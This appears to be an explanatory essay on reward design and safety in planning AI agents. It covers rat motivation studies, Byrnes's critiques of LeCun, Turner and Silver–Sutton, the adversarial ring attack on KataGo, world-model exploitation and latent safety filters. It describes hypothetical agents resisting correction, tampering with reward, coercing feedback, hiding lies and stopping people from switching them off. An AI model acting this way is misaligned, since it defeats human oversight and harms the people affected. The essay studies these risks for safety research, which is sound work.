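*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) reports an experiment on 12 rats that tested whether the value of a learned signal can change without new learning. Tubes delivered liquid straight into the rats' mouths. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound before the rat received a solution about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever, on the opposite wall, came before sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever and retreated from the salt lever, some pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

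The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that make the body react as if it were dangerously short of sodium, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it and gnawed it, even though they had only ever found the salt solution disgusting. Their interest in the sugar and control levers did not change. When the salt solution later followed the lever again, the rats now liked the taste, but the lever became no more attractive. Days later, with their sodium restored, the rats mostly lost interest in the salt lever.

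A critic that learns only from past outcomes could not have produced this. Its record contained dozens of unpleasant experiences with the lever and no pleasant ones, so it would have had to taste the salt in the new state before revising its estimate. Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*:

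V(now) = r + log κ + g·V(next)

Here r is the learned value of what the signal predicts, g is the discount and κ is the current state of the body. In the normal state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. Suppose r is −3 and nothing of value follows. If the lack of sodium raises κ to 100, log κ is about 4.6 and the lever's value rises from −3 to 1.6.

The formula describes the reversal but does not explain why it affected only one lever. For the reversal to be that specific, the rat must remember which taste the lever predicts separately from how bad the taste was. Robinson and Berridge argue that the rats had such a memory of the taste and that their brains re-evaluated it. They also measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after a burst of activity, in the brains of 21 other rats. In one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, the salt lever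 and the sodium shortage together raised Fos by 1,700% over the level in untreated rats. The shortage alone had smaller effects in fewer regions.

Other work supports the idea that the reward itself depends on the body's needs. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that dopamine neurons in six rats responded differently to salt when the animals lacked sodium. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) reproduces such responses with a reward function that includes the distance from a healthy state. These results concern salt already in the mouth, whereas Robinson and Berridge's rats reacted to a dry lever.

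The experiment counts against a purely learned critic but fits LeCun's design fairly well. In that design, the planner will approach the lever on the first trial if the world model predicts a salty taste, the state includes a sodium shortage, and a fixed formula assigns salt a low cost during a shortage. Byrnes offers a similar explanation, in which the thought assessors predicted salt as before but the Steering Subsystem responded differently to that prediction.

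He is not certain of it. The rats' feed surely contained a little salt, and they may sometimes have been slightly short of sodium while growing up. Their valence predictor could then have learned that salt is good in that state and generalized this to a much stronger taste. He considers this less likely but worth checking.

### How far ahead innate circuits can judge

Byrnes contrasts the salt study with an older series of experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine that seems at first to contradict it. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then tested the rats when they were thirsty, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats did not favour the lever, although sugar water would have helped with their thirst and dry pellets would not. Rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty did favour the lever.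 The others apparently still had to learn from experience that sugar water was especially good when they were thirsty.

Timing may explain the difference. In the salt study, the liquid arrived as soon as the lever withdrew. In the other experiment, a rat had to press the lever, walk to a feeding compartment and open a flap. Balleine noticed that rats that had learned to press while hungry kept pressing when they were full, but seldom opened the flap to get the food. Byrnes concludes that predictions of bodily reactions fade within seconds, whereas the valence predictor predicts much further ahead.

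Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick in the evening. The next morning he set off to buy more watermelon and felt nauseous only when he got close to the stalls. Byrnes has since added that this example oversimplifies the human case, because after such a morning even the thought of watermelon can make a person feel sick.

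The different results for sugar water and salt also have other possible explanations. The two substances may engage different innate circuits. Prior experience matters too. When experimenters used weaker sugar water, thirsty rats pressed the lever for it without special training, perhaps because it tasted like the plain water they had drunk all their lives.

If timing is the main cause, rats have something like LeCun's planning horizon. Innate circuits can evaluate what is about to happen, but later outcomes require a learned value. The rats' horizon seems to be only a few seconds, so a fixed drive influences most of their longer plans only through what the critic has learned from it. A machine could apply its fixed cost further ahead, as far as its world model stays accurate.

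### Learned values that do not aim at reward

Alex Turner, who also works on AI alignment, draws a hopeful conclusion from the gap between reward and learned value. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward strengthens whatever computations in the network led to it, but does not make the network seek reward. The child in the example may come to want chocolate itself. If so, she has no reason to want an electrode that stimulates her reward circuits, since it would not bring her any. An agent with values like hers would judge a plan to tamper with its reward by what it wants now, and would often reject it.

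Turner later wrote in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that the opposite assumption had led him to waste thousands of hours proving theorems about power-seeking. A reader of *“The Era of Experience”* made a related point to Byrnes, suggesting that reinforcement learning might give an agent attractions and aversions it does not fully understand, much as people seem not to fully understand many of their own values. The reader added that even a very intelligent agent need not turn these into an explicit plan to maximize reward.

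Byrnes agrees that learned values can differ from reward, and his example of people who avoid addictive drugs depends on it, but he disagrees about how reassuring this is. A person who takes naltrexone tampers with her reward to protect the values she already has. An agent could likewise resist an engineer's correction because the correction would change what it wants. An agent that is indifferent to reward also won't necessarily care about people. It may want an odd mixture of things and still treat everyone as an obstacle.

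For LeCun's design, Turner's argument applies only to the trained parts, since the planner seeks a low computed cost by design.

### Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward

Byrnes wrote *"The Era of Experience"* in reply to a preprint by David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, and Byrnes agrees. Silver and Sutton propose to build the reward from measurable signals such as heart rate, exam results, profit or energy use. A neural network would choose and combine the signals to suit the user's request. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction would then be used to adjust the network, so that a little human feedback could guide a lot of independent learning.

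Byrnes objects that an agent could score well on all of these signals in ways nobody wants. For example, it could strap the step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to lengthen her sleep or force her to exercise. Silver said in a podcast that an agent which noticed people's distress would change course before it did much damage, though he did not claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that such an agent could also suppress the signs of distress or force people to give good feedback. He argues that a clever way of choosing among rewards does not help if every reward the network can choose leads to dangerous behaviour.

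One reader was more optimistic about the feedback. They argued that an agent is too weak to force anyone to do anything while its values are forming, so its clumsy attempts would earn bad ratings and it would learn to dislike coercion. That is plausible and resembles Turner's view, but the same training could equally teach the agent to avoid getting caught. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. If the reward function depends only on behaviour, the two are the same in practice, because it can punish only the lies that someone discovers.

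Another reader argued that companies will have to solve the problem anyway, because an agent that cheats on its tests will not learn to do useful work. Byrnes answered that people could use a reward button and press it only once they were sure the work had succeeded, for example when the money was in their bank account. He thinks this would be enough to train profitable agents and would keep working until an agent became capable of seizing the button. The reader replied that waiting for human judgement gives up much of the benefit of automation. Byrnes disagreed, because people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one.

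### Where human kindness comes from

Byrnes thinks a planning agent that watches kind people would learn only facts from them, not kindness. In his example, someone who sees a man named Ahmed queue for ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but this gives her a reason to join only if she already wants some. Most people are also inclined to fit in and to copy those they like. Byrnes attributes this to innate social rewards, which a machine will lack unless somebody builds them in. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he argues that these rewards make kindness seem natural to us and callousness seem like an anomaly.

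LeCun sees language models' imitation of people as a weakness, but Byrnes thinks it is the main reason they behave fairly decently, because their first stage of training turns human text directly into behaviour. An agent that chooses actions by planning to keep a cost function low would not acquire human decency in this way.

Byrnes therefore wants researchers to study what a reward function should contain. He writes that a 300-page reinforcement-learning textbook may spend a few paragraphs on this question and the rest on how to maximize the reward. Small changes to the reward function can have large effects. For example, reversing the rewards for winning and losing at the board game Othello makes the same program become expert at losing. In reply to a reader's question, Byrnes counted existing methods that infer goals from human behaviour as part of this field.

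A companion essay, *Reward Function Design*, treats human social instincts as an existence proof that some reward function can produce agents that are not ruthless, but this proof does not show how to code one. Byrnes warns in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* that the circuits behind altruism need not match the dictionary definition, so engineers cannot simply program that definition.

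His July 2026 essay *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* proposes two relevant mechanisms. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to believe that a friend is happy and unpleasant to believe that she is suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to believe that an admired person thinks well of you. Both respond to what the agent believes about another mind, so they could in principle penalize a lie that nobody discovers, just as an honest person can feel ashamed merely imagining what a friend would think of a lie. LeCun's intrinsic cost also scores imagined states, so it might do the same if designers could recognize a planned lie in the latent representation.

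Byrnes does not think copying these mechanisms would be enough. Sympathy on its own favours keeping everyone in drugged bliss, the outcome he also described in his earlier critique of LeCun's social drives. The desire for approval could restrain this, because people also take pride in being honest and respecting others' wishes, but a very powerful agent might win approval by altering people's brains. He argues that some people want to deserve the good opinion of a fictional character, whom they cannot manipulate, so pride can work even when no one could find them out. But he also argues that people with unchecked power often behave worse. He concludes that virtues can survive a great imbalance of power but will not do so automatically.

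The engineering is also unfinished. The agent needs concepts of human emotions that other parts of the system can recognize, it must use them when it thinks about people, and those thoughts must trigger the reward. To get these concepts, Byrnes leans towards letting a model learn about emotions from video and then searching its representations for them. The difficulty of reading meaning from a learned representation would then return. He also has to choose whom the agent should care about, since a test for faces and voices might exclude some people and include teddy bears.

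In the discussion of these notes, a reader suggested that engineers could make AI systems averse to risk instead of giving them human-like drives. Such a system would prefer a small guaranteed payment to a gamble on taking power, whatever else it wanted. Byrnes replied that this preference could make it a bad adviser. Suppose people ask it how to stop a dangerous rival AI and pay $500 for a plan they like. A system that would choose a sure $500 over rebelling may also offer a pleasing plan that will fail, because the plan earns the $500. The reader agreed that this was a flaw, but expected the approach to work if people let such systems carry out the protective measures themselves. Byrnes answered that a system with that much freedom could take what it wanted without being paid.

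Someone who could write the right motivation perfectly would not need to train it through rewards. A participant in the discussion of *Reward Function Design* asked why one would not give it directly to the planner, as LeCun intends to do with his intrinsic cost. Byrnes's notes describe a dilemma for anyone who has only imperfect labels. If the agent keeps learning from them, it will eventually reach situations where the labels no longer match what people meant. If it stops, its concepts will change and what it learned earlier will lose its meaning. Byrnes finds both options uncomfortable but leans towards continued learning, as happens in people. The innate circuits would then stay fixed, as LeCun wants, while the predictors that supply them with information about what is happening would keep changing.

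## Planners that search out the errors of critics and world models

A planner uses learned predictors to estimate the cost of many plans, then picks the plan with the lowest estimate. This favours plans whose cost the predictors happen to underestimate. A critic that is right on average over all plans will therefore usually underestimate the cost of the plan the agent carries out.

### The cheapest-looking plan

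*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in business decisions, where the option with the best estimate tends to disappoint. Suppose that every plan open to a robot costs 20, and that the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the planner considers ten plans and picks the one with the lowest estimate, that estimate is 18.46 on average, which is 1.54 below the plan's true cost.

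The online guide *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives this figure for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. An approximation in John D. Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives about 3.2 for a thousand. Correlated errors and heavier tails change these numbers considerably.

| Plans compared | Independent normal errors | Normal errors with correlation 0.75 | Independent errors with heavier tails |
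|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4.8 |

Correlation between the plans' errors reduces the underestimate, because an error that all plans share cannot favour any of them. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the average underestimate is multiplied by √(1 − r), which is one half at r = 0.75. Plans that pass through similar states probably have similar errors, so searching a hundred variants of one plan should produce a smaller underestimate than searching a hundred unrelated plans.

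The last column uses a Laplace distribution, which has the same standard deviation but produces very large errors more often. With normal errors, each tenfold increase in the number of plans adds less than the one before, and ten billion plans give only 6.4. With Laplace errors, every tenfold increase adds about 1.6. The harm from extra search therefore depends on how bad the critic's rare, extreme errors are, which can't be inferred from its average error.

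Real plans are not equally good, and Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulations confirms that the disappointment shrinks as the true values differ more. Suppose the true costs of 100 plans vary as much as the critic's errors do, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. The chosen plan's estimated cost is then 3.5 lower than the average plan's. Searching was still worthwhile, but only half of that reduction is real, and the other half is the critic's error.

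Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards the average by an amount that depends on its uncertainty. In this example, the planner would halve every plan's apparent advantage. That corrects the forecast but leaves the ranking unchanged, because all the estimates are equally uncertain.

The ranking changes when some plans are less familiar than others. Suppose all plans are equally good, but the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for 100 familiar plans and 2 for 10 unfamiliar ones. The critic underestimates the cost of the best-looking familiar plan by about 1.25 and that of the best-looking unfamiliar plan by about 3.1, so the planner will usually choose an unfamiliar plan even though it is no better. Bayesian adjustment would prevent this only if the agent knows how uncertain its critic is about plans unlike the critic's training data.

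### The agent as adversary

In his critique of LeCun's paper, Byrnes argues that the agent acts as an adversary against its own cost module. The critic and the frozen recognizer of human happiness in his reconstruction of the intrinsic cost are both learned networks, and both have to handle situations unlike their training data. This is harder than if such situations arose only by chance, because the agent searches for situations with a low cost, and a network's errors can make the cost of a situation misleadingly low.

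In his example for the recognizer, an agent's cost falls when it watches films of happy people. The agent starts making its own films and, while adjusting the editing software's settings, finds that a certain texture lowers the cost far more than any real smile. It then plays the result on a loop. If people might switch the film off, the agent also has a reason to stop them.

For the critic, Byrnes imagines an agent that can invent new technology and so can take actions that would change the world in unprecedented ways. If the critic wrongly assigns a very low cost to one strange plan, the search will tend to find it. He adds that the agent would not regard this as exploiting an error, because the plan would look like a brilliant solution.

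Whether search reaches such errors depends on what the agent can do and predict. A robot arm planning its next few seconds of movement has few ways to produce a misleading texture, and to plan one it would also need a world model that predicts the texture's effect on the recognizer. An agent that edits films doesn't need that prediction, because it can find the texture by trial and error, and its critic then learns that the texture precedes low costs.

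Feedback corrects some of these errors but not others. If the world model was wrong, the next camera image differs from its prediction and the agent can replan. If the critic was wrong, the intrinsic costs that follow differ from its forecast, and training can correct it unless the mistake was fatal or irreversible. But if the recognizer was wrong, nothing in the agent's experience reveals the error. The film does produce a low intrinsic cost, and the critic learns to forecast that cost accurately. LeCun's rule that training must never change the intrinsic cost prevents the agent from correcting this mistake, so people have to notice it and rewrite the cost.

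Lee and colleagues mention evidence that frozen JEPA world models rank candidate actions wrongly and that frequent replanning hides these errors. But replanning cannot undo some mistakes, such as a spill.

Byrnes offers toy examples, not experiments, but there is evidence that accurate networks contain errors that a search can find. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) points out that even image classifiers that match people on ordinary pictures fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause a mistake. The paper uses the board game Go to test whether an agent that searches before it acts is more robust.

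### How a ring of stones beat KataGo

A Go program does not have to learn a world model, since the rules fully determine the board position after any move. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, learns a policy that suggests moves and a value network that estimates its chance of winning. It combines them in a tree search, whose size researchers measure in visits per move. It thus resembles an agent of LeCun's type with a perfect world model and a learned critic.

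Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but could not see its weights. It first learned to win by making KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers hard-coded a rule against such passes, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

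Repeating the training against the version with this rule produced a different attack. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search and 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At a million visits, the attack won 82% of 50 games. At ten million, which can take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, it still won 72%.

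The adversary loses to amateur Go players. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

More search helps because KataGo searches with the exact rules of Go, so a deep enough search finds the capture. When the search stops short of the capture, KataGo relies on its value network, as LeCun's planner relies on its critic beyond the horizon. Ordinary training did not correct the network, possibly because KataGo learns by playing against itself. An opponent with the same blind spot is unlikely to exploit it, so KataGo would not have had the losses it needed to learn about rings.

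In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had already started a small share of its training games from positions typical of the attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

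| Defence | Games lost to attacks seen in training, or to the original attack | Games lost to new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions | None against the original attack | 91% at 512 visits (December 2023 version); 56% at 65,536 visits (May 2024 version) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 81% at 512 visits, but 4% at 4,096; another attacker won 42% at 65,536 |
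| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits, without training against it | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The attacker that won 91% of its games used a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. Nearly all the other reliable attacks were variations on the ring, which a human player can easily handle. New attacks often took much less computation than the systems they beat, and the one that won 81% of its games took less than 5% as much.

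Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a known attack takes little computation, and that complete protection might be possible with a large enough collection of attacks. In their nine rounds, however, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. Wang and colleagues also found some reason to think that much more defensive training might make attacks impractical. After KataGo's first defensive training, their attacker needed more computation for each gain in its win rate.

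These results are evidence that great skill and an exact world model do not make a critic's errors harmless. They do not show how often an ordinary robot would run into such errors, because KataGo faced an opponent that had trained for over 2,000 GPU-days to beat it. A household robot has no such opponent, but its own planner searches out the critic's errors. The planner has far less computation for each decision, but it has direct access to the critic, including the gradients that show how to lower the critic's output.

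### Search through a learned world model

Outside games, an agent must also learn how the world works, and a search can exploit errors in that knowledge too. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, including LeCun, measured this in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) using DINO-WM, the planner with a frozen encoder. For each plan, they subtracted the predicted distance to the goal from the actual distance after running the plan in the simulator. In a maze task, this gap grew steadily as the planner used gradients to improve its actions, because the predicted distance fell while the actual distance did not.

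The gap stayed close to zero when they used the cross-entropy method instead. Without using gradients, this method samples many action sequences, keeps the best, samples new ones around them and repeats.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, explain the problem with gradients in one line. Let ε(a) be the world model's optimism about a sequence of actions a, so that the predicted cost is C_pred(a) = C_true(a) − ε(a). A planner that follows the gradient to lower the predicted cost then moves in the direction

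−∇C_pred(a) = −∇C_true(a) + ∇ε(a)

Increasing the first term improves the real outcome, while increasing the second makes the model's prediction more optimistic. If the easy real improvements run out first, further search mostly increases this optimism.

In H-JEPA, a three-level planner that LeCun co-developed, the real error of plans began to rise late in the search while the predicted error kept falling. Researchers tested the planner on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, carrying out the plans from different stages of the search at 720 points. The real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps of the search and to 22.8 after 30, then rose to 23.4 after 90. The gap between predicted and real error nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. In failed runs, the planner more often set subgoals inside walls.

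Liu and colleagues also gave the same world model groups of eight candidate plans and measured how often it picked the one that was actually best. It did so 27% of the time when the candidates were recorded movements, about twice the 12.5% expected by chance, but only 12% of the time when they were the winners of eight separate gradient searches. The model could no longer distinguish good plans from bad ones once the search had selected them for low predicted cost.

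Planners that don't use gradients can also exploit a world model's errors. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added a higher level to LeWM that searches for subgoals with the cross-entropy method. When they tested its forecasts over two stages, the plans it chose appeared to end almost exactly at the target, with an error of 0.011, compared with 0.216 for recorded actions. But the first subgoal in those plans had an error of 0.347, compared with 0.081 for recorded actions. The cost measured only the end of each plan, so the search found plans that scored well there even though their earlier steps made little sense.

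A low average prediction error does not rule this out. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) proves a bound on regret, which is how much worse the chosen action is than the best one. For a single step, the bound is

regret ≤ 2c₀ · max over a of √R(a)

where R(a) is the model's training risk for action a and c₀ is a constant. The maximum means that the guarantee is only as good as the model's worst action. For a plan of T steps, the bound is roughly T times as large.

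These experiments measure whether a robot reaches its goal, but the same formula applies to a guardrail. Suppose a plan moves a robot's arm through a person's position and incurs a penalty of 1,000. The gradient strongly favours any change that removes the predicted collision. Moving the arm aside does this, but so does a slightly odd movement that the world model wrongly predicts will miss the person. If the odd movement takes less effort, the planner will choose it. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the world model predicts no collision for either movement.

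### Training on what the planner finds

One remedy is to carry out the planner's own plans, record what happens and retrain the world model on the results. Agrawal and colleagues tried this with a simulator. They also tried adversarial training, which does not require a simulator. It changes recorded states and actions slightly in the direction that most increases the model's prediction error, then trains the model to predict the correct next state from the changed inputs.

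| Task | Gradient search, original model | After training on the planner's own plans | After adversarial training | Cross-entropy method, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Reacher | 42% | Not tested | 76% | 66% |

Training on the planner's own plans helped in one task out of three and did not reduce the gap between predicted and real outcomes. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data was probably not the main cause. The predicted cost has many small dips where a gradient search gets stuck, and the extra data did not smooth them out. Adversarial training smoothed them out and reduced the gap. With this training, the planner matched or beat the cross-entropy method on these four tasks in about a tenth of the time.

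Adversarial training also has limits. Changes that are too large make the model worse, and nobody has yet shown that the method works fast enough on a real robot. It also covers only small departures from recorded actions, whereas Byrnes worries about plans unlike any on record. The results in Go also suggest caution, since the program still lost to new attackers after nine rounds of attack and defence.

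LeCun's agent keeps learning as it works, so it automatically trains on its own plans. Outside a simulator, however, it gets corrected for a bad plan only after carrying it out.

### Ensembles and pessimism

Another remedy is to train several networks and treat their disagreement as a warning. TD-MPC2, the planner with five critics, uses a version of this in training. Averaging five critics' forecasts reduces the selection error for 100 equally good plans from 2.5 to 1.1 if their errors are independent, but only to 2.3 if the correlation between any two critics' errors is 0.8. Running five critics takes about five times the computation of running one.

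A pessimistic planner goes further and uses the highest of the cost forecasts. This can help the kitchen robot whose hot plates were all red in training. Suppose it has three critics that started training from different random weights. All three predict a cost of 10 for a hot red plate, but they attribute different amounts to heat and redness: 3 and 7, 5 and 5, and 8 and 2. For a hot black plate, they predict only the heat amounts, which are 3, 5 and 8. The pessimistic planner uses 8, so it takes the detour, which has a cost of 7, and avoids the burn.

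The same rule makes the robot overcautious. For a cold red plate the forecasts are 7, 5 and 2, so the planner assigns a cost of 7 to a harmless plate. An agent that avoids whatever its critics disagree about may also never collect the experience that would settle the disagreement. This avoidance conflicts with LeCun's curiosity drive.

Pessimism fails when all the networks make the same mistake, and the Go results suggest that this can happen even when different teams train them. The adversary trained only against KataGo also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Both programs are superhuman, while the adversary loses to amateurs. People have since used ring attacks to beat several other top programs. If these programs were combined into an ensemble, they might well all rate the ring as safe. Several frozen critics that estimate human happiness would similarly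 make the same mistake about the heroin drip if they had been trained on the same questionnaire.

### Staying near the data

Recent work on JEPA planners mostly tries to keep the search close to actions in the world model's training data. Liu and colleagues trained a network on recorded movements to propose plans for a given goal. The frozen world model is used to choose among the proposals, after at most a few gradient steps with a penalty for moving far from the original proposal. On the maze task, success rose from 67.6% for H-JEPA to 78.7% with selection alone and to 89.1% with five gradient steps, which took about a twenty-sixth of the computation. Longer refinement did not help. In a test with one world model, the success rate was 94.7% with two steps and 90.7% with twenty.

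Caselli and colleagues started their high-level search from recorded actions instead of random ones. For goals 75 steps away on Push-T, this raised success from 15.3% to 32.7%, compared with 18.0% for LeWM without the higher level. At 50 steps, the planner beat LeWM only when it also kept its first sequence of subgoals instead of revising them, but at 75 steps keeping them hurt performance.

In *Skill-JEPA*, Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed how the planner generates actions. A standard planner begins with random commands to each joint, whereas a walking robot's recorded movements coordinate its legs. They trained a network to turn random numbers into short movements like the recorded ones and let the planner search over those numbers. Across four tasks, success on goals 80 steps away rose from 42% to 62%. They also proved that the world model's average error on the planner's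 first candidates exceeds its error on training data by at most an amount that depends on how much the candidates differ from that data. The guarantee no longer applies directly once the planner refines its candidates and starts selecting for errors.

These methods work well, but they add another learned component that determines which plans the agent considers. If the recorded movements never include a safe way around a child, the proposed plans may not either.

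Byrnes objects that the agents he worries about must be inventive. He is looking for an intrinsic cost that would be safe in an agent capable of human-level scientific research, and such an agent must consider plans unlike any it has seen. A limit strict enough to exclude every plan that the critic might misjudge would also exclude new inventions.

The conflict is less severe for movements than for their consequences. Liu and colleagues' maze planner also succeeded on 92% of new pairs of starting points and goals, because it could combine familiar movements into new routes. A laboratory robot could similarly combine pouring, heating and stirring to produce a compound that nobody has made before. Its world model might predict every movement correctly, but its critic would not have been trained on the compound's effects on people.

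## Guardrails as penalties, constraints and learned safety filters

A guardrail can be a penalty, which adds to the cost of a dangerous plan, or a constraint, which forbids the plan. The difference matters when breaking the rule would lower the task cost by more than the penalty. Suppose a warehouse robot would lower its task cost by 12 if it cut through an aisle full of people, and a guardrail adds a penalty of 10. The shortcut still lowers the total cost by 2, so the planner takes it. If the guardrail is a constraint, the planner discards the shortcut before comparing costs, no matter how much it would lower the task cost.

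LeCun's design adds guardrail terms to the task cost, which makes them penalties, although he writes in his MIT slides that guardrail modules "implement constraints". A penalty works like a constraint only if it exceeds anything the agent could gain by breaking the rule. When the harm is uncertain, even a penalty of 1,000 may be too small. A 0.5% chance of hitting someone adds only 5 to the average cost, which is less than the 12 gained by breaking the rule. LeCun mentions in the slides that a planner can prepare for the worst case instead of the average one. It would then count the full 1,000, but it would also reject almost every movement near people, since nearly all carry some tiny risk. Designers of a constraint face the same choice, because they must decide how likely a harm has to be before a plan is forbidden.

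A planner with constraints also needs a fallback, such as braking, because it has no permitted plan when every available one breaks the rule. A planner with penalties can still pick the least bad plan.

A penalty may not stop a trained policy from doing what it penalizes. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) used DreamerV3 to teach a simulated robot arm to lift a green block from between two red ones. They rewarded the lift, penalized knocking over a red block and tried several weights for these terms, but the arm still knocked over a red block in 36% of 50 runs.

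### A constraint is only as good as its detector

A constraint forbids whatever a detector classifies as a violation. If the detector misses a harmful action, the system can take that action to complete its task without violating the constraint.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a Franka robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax had to stay below 72°C. A simple readout from ordinary camera images classified 87% of the images correctly, but most images were safe, and its average accuracy over the safe and unsafe classes was 62.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Adding an infrared camera raised that average to 98.8%.

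They then trained a controller on each kind of data to take over and protect the wax. With infrared, it lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With the ordinary camera alone, it often intervened but left the pan on the hotplate in 85% of trials, because it had not learned that lifting the pan would help. In another version, the world model received only ordinary images but had to predict the infrared ones during training. This controller lifted the pan every time, though at more varied temperatures and often earlier than necessary, because it still had no infrared input.

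### Computing when failure is still avoidable

Even a perfect accident detector can't prevent an accident if it responds only after the accident has happened. Suppose a trolley approaches a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 1 metre to stop. If it is still moving at 2 metres per second when it is 0.8 metres from the wall, a crash is certain even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

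Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a method from control theory, finds all such doomed states. Engineers define a margin, ℓ(s), which is positive in safe states and negative in failures. For the trolley, it is the distance to the wall. They then solve

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}

where f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. V(s) is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. At 0.8 metres it is −0.2, because even full braking would end 0.2 metres too far. At 1.5 metres it is 0.5.

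A safety filter uses V to check each action proposed by whatever controls the robot. If the action leads to a state where V is above a small threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the action that has the highest V.

V resembles a critic, but it gives the smallest margin along a path instead of the sum over all steps. A path with a margin of 5 at 99 steps and −2 at one step has a sum of 493, which looks excellent, but a minimum of −2. V also isn't limited to a planning horizon, so a correct V would detect slow harms that a short plan misses.

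A control barrier function, B, allows gentler corrections. B is positive throughout some region that contains no failures, and in every state at least one action satisfies

B(f(s, a)) ≥ α·B(s)

for a fixed α of at least 0 and below 1. If α is 0.9 and B is now 1, the next state must have a B of at least 0.9, and the one after that at least 0.81. The robot can approach the edge of the region but never cross it. Among the actions that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the robot was about to do.

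If engineers know the true state, the true dynamics and the full set of failures, they can prove mathematically that a robot starting inside the safe region always has an action that keeps it there, so it can avoid failure forever. Reachability analysis finds the largest such region. This guarantee is safety by construction in the full sense, and it holds no matter how badly the task controller behaves.

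V is hard to compute. A grid with 100 values per variable has a million cells for three variables and a trillion for six. A latent representation can have hundreds of variables, so researchers have to train a network to approximate V there.

### Safety filters in latent space

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy built such a filter. Its override rule and threshold are fixed code, but everything the rule depends on is learned: the world model (DINO-WM on the real robot), a failure classifier trained on labelled images, V and the fallback policy. The learned V, which *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) calls a safety critic, can go wrong as other critics do.

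The first test used a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly. From 250 starting states where a perfect controller could avoid the obstacle, the filter that worked from images avoided it in 240. A filter that also learned V, but was given the true state and dynamics, avoided it in 246. Approximating V was therefore enough to lose the guarantee, even when nothing else was learned.

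In the task with the coloured blocks, the filter lowered the failure rate from 36% to 20%. In one example, V turned negative halfway through the movement, when the red blocks began to tip, while the failure classifier detected a failure only once they had fallen. The team also had a Franka arm lift an open bag of Skittles by the wrong end, using a policy trained on bags sealed on the inside. The arm spilled sweets in 73.4% of 15 runs without the filter and 26.4% with it. In three of the four remaining failures, only one sweet fell out. The same filter restrained a human operator and barely interfered with a well-trained policy.

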